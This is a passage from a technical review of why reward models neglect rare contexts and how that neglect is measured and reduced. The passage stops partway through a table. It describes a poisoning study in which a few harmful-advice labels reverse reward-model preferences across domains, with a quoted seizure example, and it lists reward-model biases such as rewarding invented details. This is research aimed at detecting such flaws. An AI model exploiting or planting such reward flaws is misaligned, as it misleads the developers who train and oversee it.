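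The same paper offers a way to detect such conflicts without knowing their source. Its models predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number, so they can be used to estimate how much of the variation in scores the visible input explains. In one version, the input explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. If the missing information is available, adding it to the input is a more direct test. This should shrink the gap, whereas more data or a larger model would leave it in place.

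### Competition inside the model

Even with all the relevant information and plenty of examples, a model may lack the capacity to learn everything. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study a simple model that must handle a mixture of tasks with a limited number of shared features. They prove that the best such model keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. A feature's strength is how much of the task's output it accounts for.

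Suppose a common task has 98% of the data and a rare one has 2%, and the j-th feature of each has strength 1/j². A feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data, so the common task's sixth feature has a utility of 0.98/36, or about 0.027, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.02. A model with room for six features will learn six for the common task and none for the rare one, even with unlimited data. If it were trained on the rare task alone, it would capture about 91% of that task.

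Small models also forget what they learn about rare tasks. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency did not change. Narrow models learned something from each of these batches but forgot it before the next one. Wide models had room to fit the common tasks well, and once they did, the gradients from those tasks were too weak to overwrite what the models had learned about the rare one. Such gaps are normal in reward training. With batches of 16 pairs, a context that makes up 2% of the data is missing from about 72% of batches.

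Huang and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted artificial tasks into ordinary training text, at rates from roughly 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Many reward models are near or above the top of this size range, so limited capacity may be less of a problem for them than for the small models in the study.

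Contexts can still *interfere* in a large model, which means that a training step that helps one harms another. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. If a common context makes up 98% of the training mixture and a rare one 2%, and their gradients have equal length, the benefit of each step to the rare context is proportional to 0.02 + 0.98 × the cosine. This becomes negative once the cosine falls below about −0.02, so a conflict that would hardly matter between contexts of equal size is enough to cancel all progress on the rare one.

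Conflicts this small are easy to miss. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examined a language model trained jointly on mathematics and question answering. The cosine for the whole model stayed near zero, even though some modules conflicted consistently and others reinforced each other.

The evidence from reward models is mixed. *RM-OPD* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Models trained on mathematics, code and safety together consistently performed worse than models trained on one domain at a time, and improving in one domain made them worse in others. The paper attributes this partly to opposing gradients and partly to a training signal that depends only on whether the final verdict is right, so interference between domains may not explain the whole gap. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026)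 also reports frequent gradient conflicts between domains, though in policies rather than reward models.

*Visual-ERM* (2026) found, by contrast, that a reward model trained on charts, tables and vector graphics together had the best average performance and came close to a specialised model on charts. This is probably because the three kinds of image share typical errors, such as misread text and wrong layout. Whether mixing contexts is harmful therefore depends on how much they have in common.

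Two experiments can distinguish competition from scarcity. If contexts compete, a larger model trained on the same data should narrow the gap, and a separate model trained on the rare context alone may beat the shared one. If the problem is scarcity, the separate model will usually do worse, because it can't learn from the other contexts' data.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gaps they found in personalised reward models to common preferences, which supply more frequent and more consistent gradients. That could mean either small stakes or interference. The extra training on existing minority pairs, described earlier, helped a P-RLHF model that already received the user's identity as input, so neither hidden conflict nor a shortage of data can explain the part of the gap that the training closed. The majority's loss of accuracy suggests that the two groups' preferences were competing for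 the same parameters.

### What a rare context inherits

Training on common contexts also changes a model's scores in rare ones. This often helps, as when the R3 models' English-only reward training carried over to other languages.

How much a group depends on its own training data seems to vary with how differently the model represents it from other groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a group's own data on image and text classifiers in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, a kind of controlled experiment that is missing for reward models. They varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% and kept the total constant. Accuracy did not change for some groups but rose by about 14 points over the full range for others. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model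 was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on that source.

Giving a group a larger share of the data helped most where the pre-trained model already represented the two groups differently. Neither rarity in the earlier training data nor poor initial accuracy reliably predicted which groups would benefit. If the same holds for reward models, a context's small share of the data is not by itself a good reason to collect more from it.

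Carry-over can also do harm. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two reward models that Skywork had trained on 26 million preference pairs, using 1,000 more pairs from a single domain, either medicine or finance. In each new pair, the label favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. One prompt came from the parent of a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure. The favoured answer said there was usually no need to rush to an emergency department, while the other told the parent to have the child seen that day.

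Puri and Prakash then tested the models on advice in eight domains, using pairs that a different language model had written. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based reward model preferred the sound answer every time. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven domains, which included law, careers and home safety. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%. The Qwen-based model behaved similarly.

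Fine-tuning alone does not explain the reversal. A control model was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. It preferred harmful answers in only 9.5% of the test pairs. The problem would have been hard to detect with a general test, since the two harmful Llama-based versions lost only 4.8 and 5.3 points overall on RewardBench 2. They lost 6.6 and 11.0 points on its safety section but still mostly chose correctly, so they seem to have learned to prefer a particular style of bad advice rather than harm in general.

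Most of these results come from single training runs, both reward models come from one developer, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the altered scores. The fine-tuning data also contained no pairs from the other seven domains. In a normal mixture, sound pairs from those domains would have counteracted the change. The experiment shows how far a change can spread to other domains without such pairs, and a rare context has few of them. The same design can be used to test for carry-over in general, by changing only the data from a common context and checking whether accuracy in the rare context changes.

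### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause of the gap | Kind of remedy | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Errors barely affect the average | More weight on the context, or longer training | A larger test set or a better overall average |
| Too few examples | New pairs from the context, or features shared with related contexts | More weight on pairs the model already fits |
| Hidden conflict | Input that identifies the user or the standard of judgement, or separate models | More data in the same proportions |
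| Competition inside the model | A larger model, separate components, or training that reduces gradient conflicts | More data from the common contexts |
| Harmful carry-over | Corrected labels in the source context, and counterexamples from the affected one | Longer training on the same data |

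## How is neglect measured, and how are neglected contexts found when nobody has labelled them?

To measure neglect, researchers first compute a reward model's accuracy or loss on each group. They can combine these results into a single number in several ways, but each such number can improve while some group gets worse. Suppose five groups make up 60%, 25%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the training data, and a reward model ranks 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 60% of their test pairs correctly.

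| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Mean, weighted by share | 85.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any group | 60% |
| Gap | Highest accuracy minus lowest | 30 points |
| Slope on training share | Straight line fitted to the groups' shares and accuracies | 3.8 points per 10 points of share |
| Gini coefficient | Mean difference between two groups, divided by twice the mean accuracy | 0.078 |
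| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Mean error of the worst 40% of groups | 35% |
| Rank-discounted average | Mean error of the worst three groups, with weights 1, 0.63 and 0.5 | 32% |

### What each measure hides

Worst-group accuracy measures only one group, so the group at 70% could fall to 61% without affecting it. It also depends on how finely someone has divided the data, since splitting a language into dialects can lower the figure but never raise it. The gap can mislead because it shrinks when the best group gets worse, as well as when the worst group improves.

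The slope describes a trend and can miss large differences between groups of the same size. In the example, it would still be 3.8 if all three rare groups scored 70%. In Zhao and colleagues' linear fit to the Personal-LLM results, VPL looks slightly fairer than the plain Bradley–Terry model because its slope is lower (7.4 points per 10 points of support rate, against 7.7), but VPL was less accurate for both the minority and the majority.

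The Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same accuracy, including when the model is at chance on all of them. It also doesn't depend on which groups have low accuracy, so it would stay the same if the common and rare groups swapped accuracies.

CVaR and rank-discounted averages cover several weak groups at once. CVaR can also be calculated over individual examples, which removes the need for group labels, but the worst examples then include mislabelled pairs. The rank-discounted average comes from search engine evaluation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, sort the groups from highest loss to lowest, divide the i-th loss by log₂(i + 1), and add up the first k results. The table shows this sum divided by the total of the weights, which makes it an average. Both measures require a cut-off, and the best cut-off varied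 between Liu and colleagues' datasets.

These numbers don't explain why a group scores low. Excess loss, which is the model's loss on the group minus the lowest achievable loss, comes closer to explaining it, but the lowest achievable loss is rarely known. The loss of a model trained on that group alone gives a rough upper limit for the lowest achievable loss.

### Small tests and the worst of many groups

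If a reward model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on n independent test pairs has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 50 pairs, 95% of measurements fall within about 11 points of the truth. With 1,000 pairs, they fall within about 2.5 points. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many pairs.

Picking the lowest of many measurements biases the estimate downward. Suppose 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each has 50 test pairs. On average, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 69% and the highest about 90%. The results would show a 21-point gap even though the model is equally accurate on every group. At the usual 5% level, chance is an unlikely explanation only if some group scores 62% or lower.

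The most direct remedy is to test rare groups on more pairs. With 1,000 pairs per group, the lowest of the 20 measurements would average about 77.6%. This is difficult when the test set copies the training mixture, because a test set of 1,000 pairs would include only 20 from a context with a 2% share. It is better to draw a similar number of pairs from every group and use the shares only to weight the average.

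Another remedy is to identify the worst group on one set of pairs and measure it again on a fresh set. The second measurement will average 80% if all groups are truly at 80%, so the apparent neglect will disappear, but it will average 65% if the identified group is truly at 65%.

When new pairs are unavailable, analysts can pool information across groups by moving each measurement towards the overall mean. The share of its distance from the mean that a group keeps is

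τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies and s is the standard error of the group's measurement. If τ is 5 points, a group with 50 pairs keeps 44% of its distance, so a measurement of 69% becomes about 75%. A group with 1,000 pairs keeps 94%. Pooling reduces the typical error across all groups, but it also makes a small group that really is neglected look better than it is.

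Noise of this kind affects published fairness figures. On Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues tested each user on only 20 pairs, and P-RLHF's accuracy averaged 86.5%. If every user had that same true accuracy, sampling error alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.05, a large part of the 0.078 they report. The minority accuracy of 70.3% is more reliable because it pools 300 pairs from 15 users, which gives an interval of about ±5 points. The 19-point gap to the majority is therefore well outside sampling error, even though most single users' accuracies are too noisy to be informative.

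### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers who choose among checkpoints (models saved during training) and training settings by average accuracy may discard the model that performs best on the rare group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) gives an example using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A plain classifier had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%, while the paper's method had 92.5% and 91.0%. Anyone choosing by the average would take the plain classifier. Ghosal and Li selected their models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data kept apart for such choices.

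Waterbirds has only four groups, but when there are many small groups, the worst-group score can be too noisy to use for selection. Liu and colleagues trained 16 versions of a classifier that predicts a review's star rating, treating each reviewer as a group. They ranked the versions on one set of reviewers and checked how well the ranking matched worst-group accuracy on other reviewers. Ranking by worst-group accuracy worked hardly better than ranking by average accuracy for Amazon reviews, and worse for Yelp reviews. Ranking by a version of the rank-discounted average matched best on all three datasets they tried.

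Part of the problem was that six of the 16 versions tied on worst-group accuracy, which is unsurprising when the figure depends on one reviewer with a few dozen reviews. That reviewer may also be a poor target. On the Amazon data, the plain classifier predicted the rating correctly for only 12% of the worst test reviewer's reviews, while random guessing among five ratings would get 20%. Liu and colleagues note that spam or fake reviews can affect single groups, and suggest that the group at the 10th percentile may be a more reasonable target in such data.

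When a reward model has a few large validation groups, worst-group accuracy is a sensible way to choose a checkpoint. With hundreds of users or dozens of small languages, an average over several weak groups is safer. In both cases the chosen checkpoint's validation score is biased upward, because it is the best of many noisy scores, so the final score must be measured on a third set of pairs.

### From pairwise accuracy to the trained policy

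Even a precise measurement of a reward model's accuracy in a rare context leaves doubt about how a policy trained on its scores will behave there. One reason, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, is that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. If these differ substantially from the benchmark's responses, the benchmark accuracy can be misleading. The problem may be worse in languages whose only benchmark is a translation from English.

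Accuracy also depends only on which of two scores is higher. Margins of 0.01 and 3 count as equally correct, but they give the policy very different signals. *RewardBench 2* (2025) cites evidence that the outcome of training depends on the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses, as well as on the model's accuracy.

Another reason is that training pushes the policy towards high scores, including those the reward model gives by mistake. In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy ended with quite different *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable return. Two errors lower accuracy equally, even though one may be easy for the policy to exploit and the other may affect a response the policy would never produce.

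Accuracy is nevertheless the most useful simple measure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared many metrics and found that accuracy best predicted which of the resulting policies people preferred. The benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with those preferences, accounting for about 59% of the variation. The results also suggest that a reward model's lower-bound performance may be a better predictor than its typical performance, which is a reason to look at weak contexts even when only overall quality matters.

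How far developers can trust accuracy depends on how they use the scores. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* strongly predicts how well a reward model does in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. Developers could check for neglect more directly by collecting the policy's responses in the rare context and asking people who know that context to compare them.

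### Groups inferred from errors or a few labels

The measures above mostly assume that someone has assigned each test pair to a group. When nobody has, one option is to look for *error slices*, coherent subsets of the data on which the model's loss exceeds its average loss by some threshold. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the search needs a separate validation set because deep models often fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes training errors a poor guide to how well they generalise. A search of training errors would miss a context whose few pairs the model has memorised.

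Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a plain model, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. A related method, EIIL, uses a first model's losses to divide the data into groups across which the model behaves least consistently. CVaR training concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, without dividing the data into groups.

If developers know what distinguishes the contexts, they can label a small sample. Ghosal and Li's probabilistic group DRO trains a classifier on such a sample and applies it to the remaining training data. A photograph with a 70% probability of a water background then counts as 0.7 of an example in the water group and 0.3 in the land group. The method calculates each group's weighted average loss and adds a term proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the sum of the group's probabilities, to allow for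 the greater uncertainty about small groups. It then minimises the largest result.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

| Method | Group labels available | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| CVaR training | Validation set | 75.9% | 64.4% |
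| EIIL | Validation set | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Probabilistic group DRO | Validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Probabilistic group DRO did about as well as group DRO with every group label, and its small lead is within the variation between runs. When Ghosal and Li kept only 5% of the validation labels, probabilistic group DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA (where 5% was 988 images). JTT fell to 76.0% on Waterbirds. JTT infers its training groups without group labels, but it needs group-labelled validation data to choose its settings.

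These are image classifiers, and each dataset has one known feature that misleads the model. In preference data, somebody would first have to suspect that a feature such as dialect matters. Annotators can help find such features with a moderate amount of labelling. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, chose which of a toxicity classifier's errors to show an annotator, who judged whether they belonged to the same slice, meaning a group of errors that share a pattern. On several slices, choosing the errors whose membership was most uncertain worked best, and 2–10% of the membership labels were enough for competitive accuracy.

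### Groups that maximise the difference in performance

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer groups while a policy is being trained and use no group labels. They start from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a critic. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the responses.
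2. A small classifier in the critic's final layer gives each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups.
3. The algorithm calculates the average return of each group and the variance between these averages. With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference.
4. It updates the policy to increase the overall return minus β times this variance.
5. It updates the classifier to make the variance as large as possible.

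The classifier is trained to find the division into groups where the policy's returns differ most, while the policy is trained to reduce that difference. The groups can change as the policy improves. Zheng and colleagues also multiply the usual penalty for straying from the original language model by the probability that a response belongs to the group with the higher return, so the policy has more freedom to change where its returns are low.

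The method was tested with Llama 2 7B on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the responses to those from ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of wins, then losses; the rest were ties.

| Method | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, two groups | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Without the variance term | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |
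| Group DRO on the inferred groups | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |
| JTT on the inferred groups | 32.1 / 20.1 | 23.4 / 10.6 | 27.9 / 23.2 |
| Full method, ten groups | 47.6 / 16.2 | 35.1 / 11.4 | 33.4 / 26.1 |

Human judges gave similar results for the full method. Most of the gain came from the variance term, since the adjusted penalty alone barely beat PPO on harmful requests. The inferred groups also helped group DRO and JTT, though less. On harmful requests, the full method won and lost equally often against DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

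The results depend on β, the weight of the variance term. The main results use β = 0.01. With β = 1, the method lost to PPO more often than it won on both harmful requests (27.4% wins, 36.9% losses) and summaries (23.7% wins, 33.3% losses). This may be because a policy can reduce the variance by doing worse on the easy group. Using ten groups instead of two helped on harmful requests but hurt on summaries, so no number of groups is clearly best.

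The experiment is weaker evidence about rare contexts, because the classifier separates high returns from low ones, so its groups reflect difficulty, and Zheng and colleagues measured win rates on whole tasks instead of results in a known rare context. The method also relies on the reward model's scores, and Zhou and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores in languages with less data. Responses in such a language could therefore be put in the easy group, where the method would give them no extra weight.

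### Searching reward models for weak spots

Since 2025, several research teams have searched reward models for biases before any policy is trained on them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) divided prompts into 20 topics, because a reward model may have a preference in one context only. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mixture of prompts.

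For each topic, a language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but makes an AI judge like the response less. The search keeps the most promising features and tests variations on them.

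Because they were picking the worst of many candidates, Wang and colleagues tested the survivors on held-out prompts and corrected for the number of candidates. After a manual check, 17 remained. They tested these on another unseen set and confirmed ten. The reward model often preferred responses with three spaces between words when users asked for political opinions. It also favoured invented details about events that never happened. These details raised the score by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

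Rare features are still easy to miss. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the first step of the search found them most reliably when a fair share of the sampled responses had the biased feature and a fair share did not. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six likely biases from 50 response pairs, and fine-tuning on data built from such biases made three reward models more robust. But a random sample of 50 pairs has a 36% chance of containing none from a context that makes up 2% of the data. The search has to sample rare contexts deliberately to find neglect in them.

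In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate reward model failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. They take a policy that has learned the annotators' preferences and, at each word or word fragment, choose a likely continuation that the reward model scores low. The result should be a good response with a low score. It counts as a failure if it scores below the response that annotators originally rejected. They generate bad responses with high scores in a similar way, then add the failures to the training data with corrected labels.

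This method finds individual errors, so someone still has to work out whether they share a context. Its training data also starts from the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks most confidently. Pairs from a neglected context would often have a high loss and be left out. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) complements this method by examining the preference data itself. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break text representations into simpler features, to describe the preferences in a dataset without fixing a list of hypotheses in advance. This could reveal an unexpected context before anyone trains a reward model on the data.

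### When an inferred group is label noise

A pair with a reversed label looks like a model error even when the model ranks it correctly. Suppose a dataset has 9,800 common pairs and 200 rare ones, and annotators reversed 5% of the labels at random. A first model that ranks every common pair correctly and is at chance on the rare ones appears to make 490 errors on common pairs and 100 on rare pairs. Only 17% of these apparent errors come from the rare context, and 84% involve reversed labels. If all 590 pairs are given extra weight, the second model would mostly learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

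An error rate of 5% is realistic, since Gureja and colleagues' check of their benchmark found that native speakers disagreed with 2% to 6% of the labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that giving extra weight to whole groups may be more resilient to noise than giving it only to misclassified examples, but group weighting requires knowing the groups.

A group of errors with nothing in common may be noise rather than a neglected context. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding error slices in classifiers, ranks slices by how consistent their errors are and how similar their members are, because some slices consist of noisy failures. One could test preference data in a similar way, by trying to predict which new pairs the reward model will get wrong from the prompt and responses, without the label. This can predict errors that come from a neglected language or topic, but not those that come from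 randomly reversed labels.

A coherent group of pairs can still be label noise, because a poor translator can damage all the Kazakh pairs in the same way, and one careless annotator may have labelled most of a topic. New annotators who know the context can settle the question by relabelling a sample without seeing the old labels or the model's scores. If they mostly confirm the old labels, the reward model is wrong about the context. If they mostly agree with the model's scores, the group is label noise. If they disagree among themselves, the pairs may be ambiguous, or the annotators may have conflicting preferences. Conflicting preferences would show up as the same people repeatedly taking the same side.

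## Does it help to give rare contexts more weight or more data?

Once developers know which context a reward model neglects, they can raise that context's share of the training signal by weighting its losses more heavily, showing its pairs more often, discarding pairs from common contexts, or obtaining new pairs from the neglected context. Only new pairs add information about that context.

### What a weight does and what it costs

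Importance weighting starts with a choice of target shares. As before, p_g is group g's share of the training mixture and L_g is its mean loss. Suppose the developer wants the group to count as if its share were q_g. The target objective is the sum of the terms q_g·L_g. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_g gives

q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ = p₁(q₁/p₁)L₁ + … + pₖ(qₖ/pₖ)Lₖ

The right-hand side is the usual average over the training mixture, with each example's loss multiplied by q_g/p_g. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the general version, which uses probability densities instead of group shares. The method assumes that a group's training examples resemble those the model will later be used on. If all the Indonesian pairs are about cooking, increasing their weight gives cooking more influence but doesn't make up for the missing topics.

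With 980 common pairs and 20 rare ones, equal target shares give each common pair a weight of 0.51 and each rare pair a weight of 25. Each group's weights then add up to 500. The price is noise, which the *effective sample size* measures:

(Σw)² / Σw²

This is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same precision, if all examples were about equally noisy. Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 12,755, so the 1,000 pairs give the same precision as about 78 equally weighted pairs. The number is this low because 20 pairs now carry half of the total weight.

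Ten times as many common pairs would barely raise the effective sample size, to 80, while 20 more rare pairs would raise it to 154. The effective sample size describes how precisely the data estimate the loss that the developer now wants to minimise. It doesn't predict accuracy, since common pairs can still teach the model features that the rare context shares.

Kimura and Hino note that the full weights are unbiased but unstable in small samples. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.71 and 5. The rare context then has 12.5% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the effective sample size is 640. The weights no longer match the target shares exactly, but they produce much less noise.

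### Why the effect of weights can fade

Statisticians developed importance weighting for simple models, which can't fit every example and so have to accept more errors in one group to reduce errors in another. A large neural network may fit every training example, in which case it doesn't face this tradeoff on the training data. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case by training a network to tell 5,000 cat pictures from 5,000 dog pictures, with weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in favor of either class.

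Byrd and Lipton found that, early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the weights had no clear effect. When they removed some of the images of one animal in another experiment, the network favoured the other animal, and weighting the losses to compensate did not correct this.

The shape of the loss explains the fading, and the Bradley–Terry loss has the same shape. At a large margin m it is close to e⁻ᵐ, so a weight w gives

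w·e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

Giving rare pairs 49 times the weight of common ones, as in the example, has the same effect as subtracting ln 49 (about 3.9) from their margins. That is a big change when margins are around 4 but a small one when they are around 40. A model that ranks every training pair correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, so the margins keep growing and the weights matter less and less.

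Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weighting. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, partly preserves it by keeping the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and did not help. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2 regularisation because its strength then determines how much effect the weighting has, and there is no obvious way to choose that strength from the shares the developer wants.

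Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theory for linear models that would also apply to a reward model's final scoring layer if the rest of the model stayed fixed. If some setting of the parameters ranks every pair correctly, gradient descent approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, however the pairs are weighted. Repeating a pair 49 times doesn't change that direction, because it doesn't change the smallest margin.

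Convergence is very slow, however. The bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it. The weights affect the model throughout that time. They also permanently affect how the model fits any data it can't separate, and contradictory judgements could easily make some preference data inseparable.

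Another solution is to change the loss. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) replaced the exponential tail with one that falls like 1/mᵅ, where m is the margin. A weight then divides the margin instead of subtracting from it. With α = 1, a weight of 49 reduces a margin of 40 to 0.8, and it shrinks larger margins by the same factor. Image classifiers trained with the new loss were up to 9 points more accurate than those trained with a weighted version of the standard cross-entropy loss. Their theory also favoured weights near the cube of the imbalance ratio between groups, so the ratio itself is not always the best weight once a model fits all its data.

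Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. They analysed a simplified network trained on data in which common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones. Without weights, the network takes about √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones. Weighting each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency removes this delay, but the network ends in the same state with or without the weights.

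They also trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and ten each of two others. With plain training, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. When they weighted each digit in inverse proportion to its frequency, the network had improved on all four digits by step 70.

Square-root weights also look safer when the imbalance is extreme. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested square-root and full inverse-frequency weights on image classifiers trained for 200 epochs. When the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest, either kind of weight raised accuracy by about 2 points. At 200 to 1, full inverse-frequency weights lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 25.3%, while square-root weights lowered it only to 35.7%.

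### Weights in short fine-tuning runs

Developers often fine-tune reward models for only one or two epochs. In a single pass, the model can't have memorised a pair before its weight applies, because it hasn't seen that pair before. Byrd and Lipton's own language experiment suggests that the weights' effect would fade only after much longer training. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. This normally takes three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle.

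Driss and colleagues tested weighting directly on reward models. They learned the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch. The weighted models had a lower test loss than the unweighted ones at every size. So weights can matter in short reward training, but these weights reflected how useful each pair was for a chosen target, not how rare its context was.

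Weighting purely by rarity has had a smaller effect in a related setting. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find and label statements in patients' messages, such as requests for an opinion or signs of distress. They used DPO on preference pairs for three epochs. Some labels are much rarer than others, and they weighted each message according to its rarest label.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the weights raised the mean F1 score, which falls with both missed and invented labels, from 72.7% to 74.7%. The model had scored 77.9% before any preference training, so the weights recovered less than half of the loss from DPO. Without the weights, a different addition that stopped the preferred answers from becoming less probable raised the score to 78.8%.

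A label's rarity was a poor predictor of whether it would benefit from all the additions together. The label that gained most had 163 examples and improved by 28 points, while another with 162 examples got 5 points worse. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that their training pairs, which focus on commonly confused labels, improved some distinctions but worsened results for closely related labels.

### Repeating rare pairs

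A developer can draw a rare pair 25 times as often instead of multiplying its loss by 25. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same objective if every training step uses all the data. In practice, training steps use small batches, which make weighting noisier than sampling. In the example, a batch of 16 usually contains no rare pair, and when one does appear, its large weight causes a sudden, large update to the model. Equal sampling puts about eight rare pairs in every batch.

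*Tempered sampling* covers the range between natural and equal shares. It draws a context with n examples with probability proportional to n^(1/τ), where τ is the *temperature*. The table applies this formula to 980 common and 20 rare pairs.

| Temperature | Rare share of draws | Times each rare pair appears in 1,000 draws | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 (natural shares) | 2% | 1 | 1,000 |
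| τ = 2 | 12.5% | 6 | 640 |
| τ = 5 | 31.5% | 16 | 184 |
| Very high τ (equal shares) | 50% | 25 | 78 |

Li and colleagues compared sampling and weighting in machine translation from English, with 600,000 Romanian sentence pairs and tens of millions in French or Czech. The model learned Romanian faster with sampling at every temperature they tried, and both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training. But a model that learns faster also starts to memorise sooner, and at temperatures of 3 and 5 it began to overfit the Romanian data while it was still improving in French.

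Their solution, Cooldown, uses τ = 5 for the first half of training and natural shares for the second. Compared with natural shares throughout, it raised BLEU, a translation score, by 3.1 points for languages with little data and lowered it by 0.2 points for those with the most. Keeping τ = 5 throughout did equally well on the low-data languages but was 1.5 points worse on the high-data ones. The schedule is easy to use in reward training, though a reward model trained for a single epoch has less time to overfit.

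*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports a much larger test, comparing several sampling settings for a speech recognition system that covers more than 1,600 languages. For languages with little data, natural shares were by far the worst and equal shares were the best. However, the developers chose an intermediate setting for the final models, with exponents of 0.5 for data sources and 0.25 for languages, because it worked well across all the data sources.

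### Discarding common pairs

Subsampling balances the groups by removing data from the larger ones. In the example, it would leave 20 pairs of each kind and throw away 96% of the data. It has still worked surprisingly well in several image and text benchmarks.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with equal sampling and group DRO, using 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. CelebA and Waterbirds are the image datasets described earlier. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

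| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
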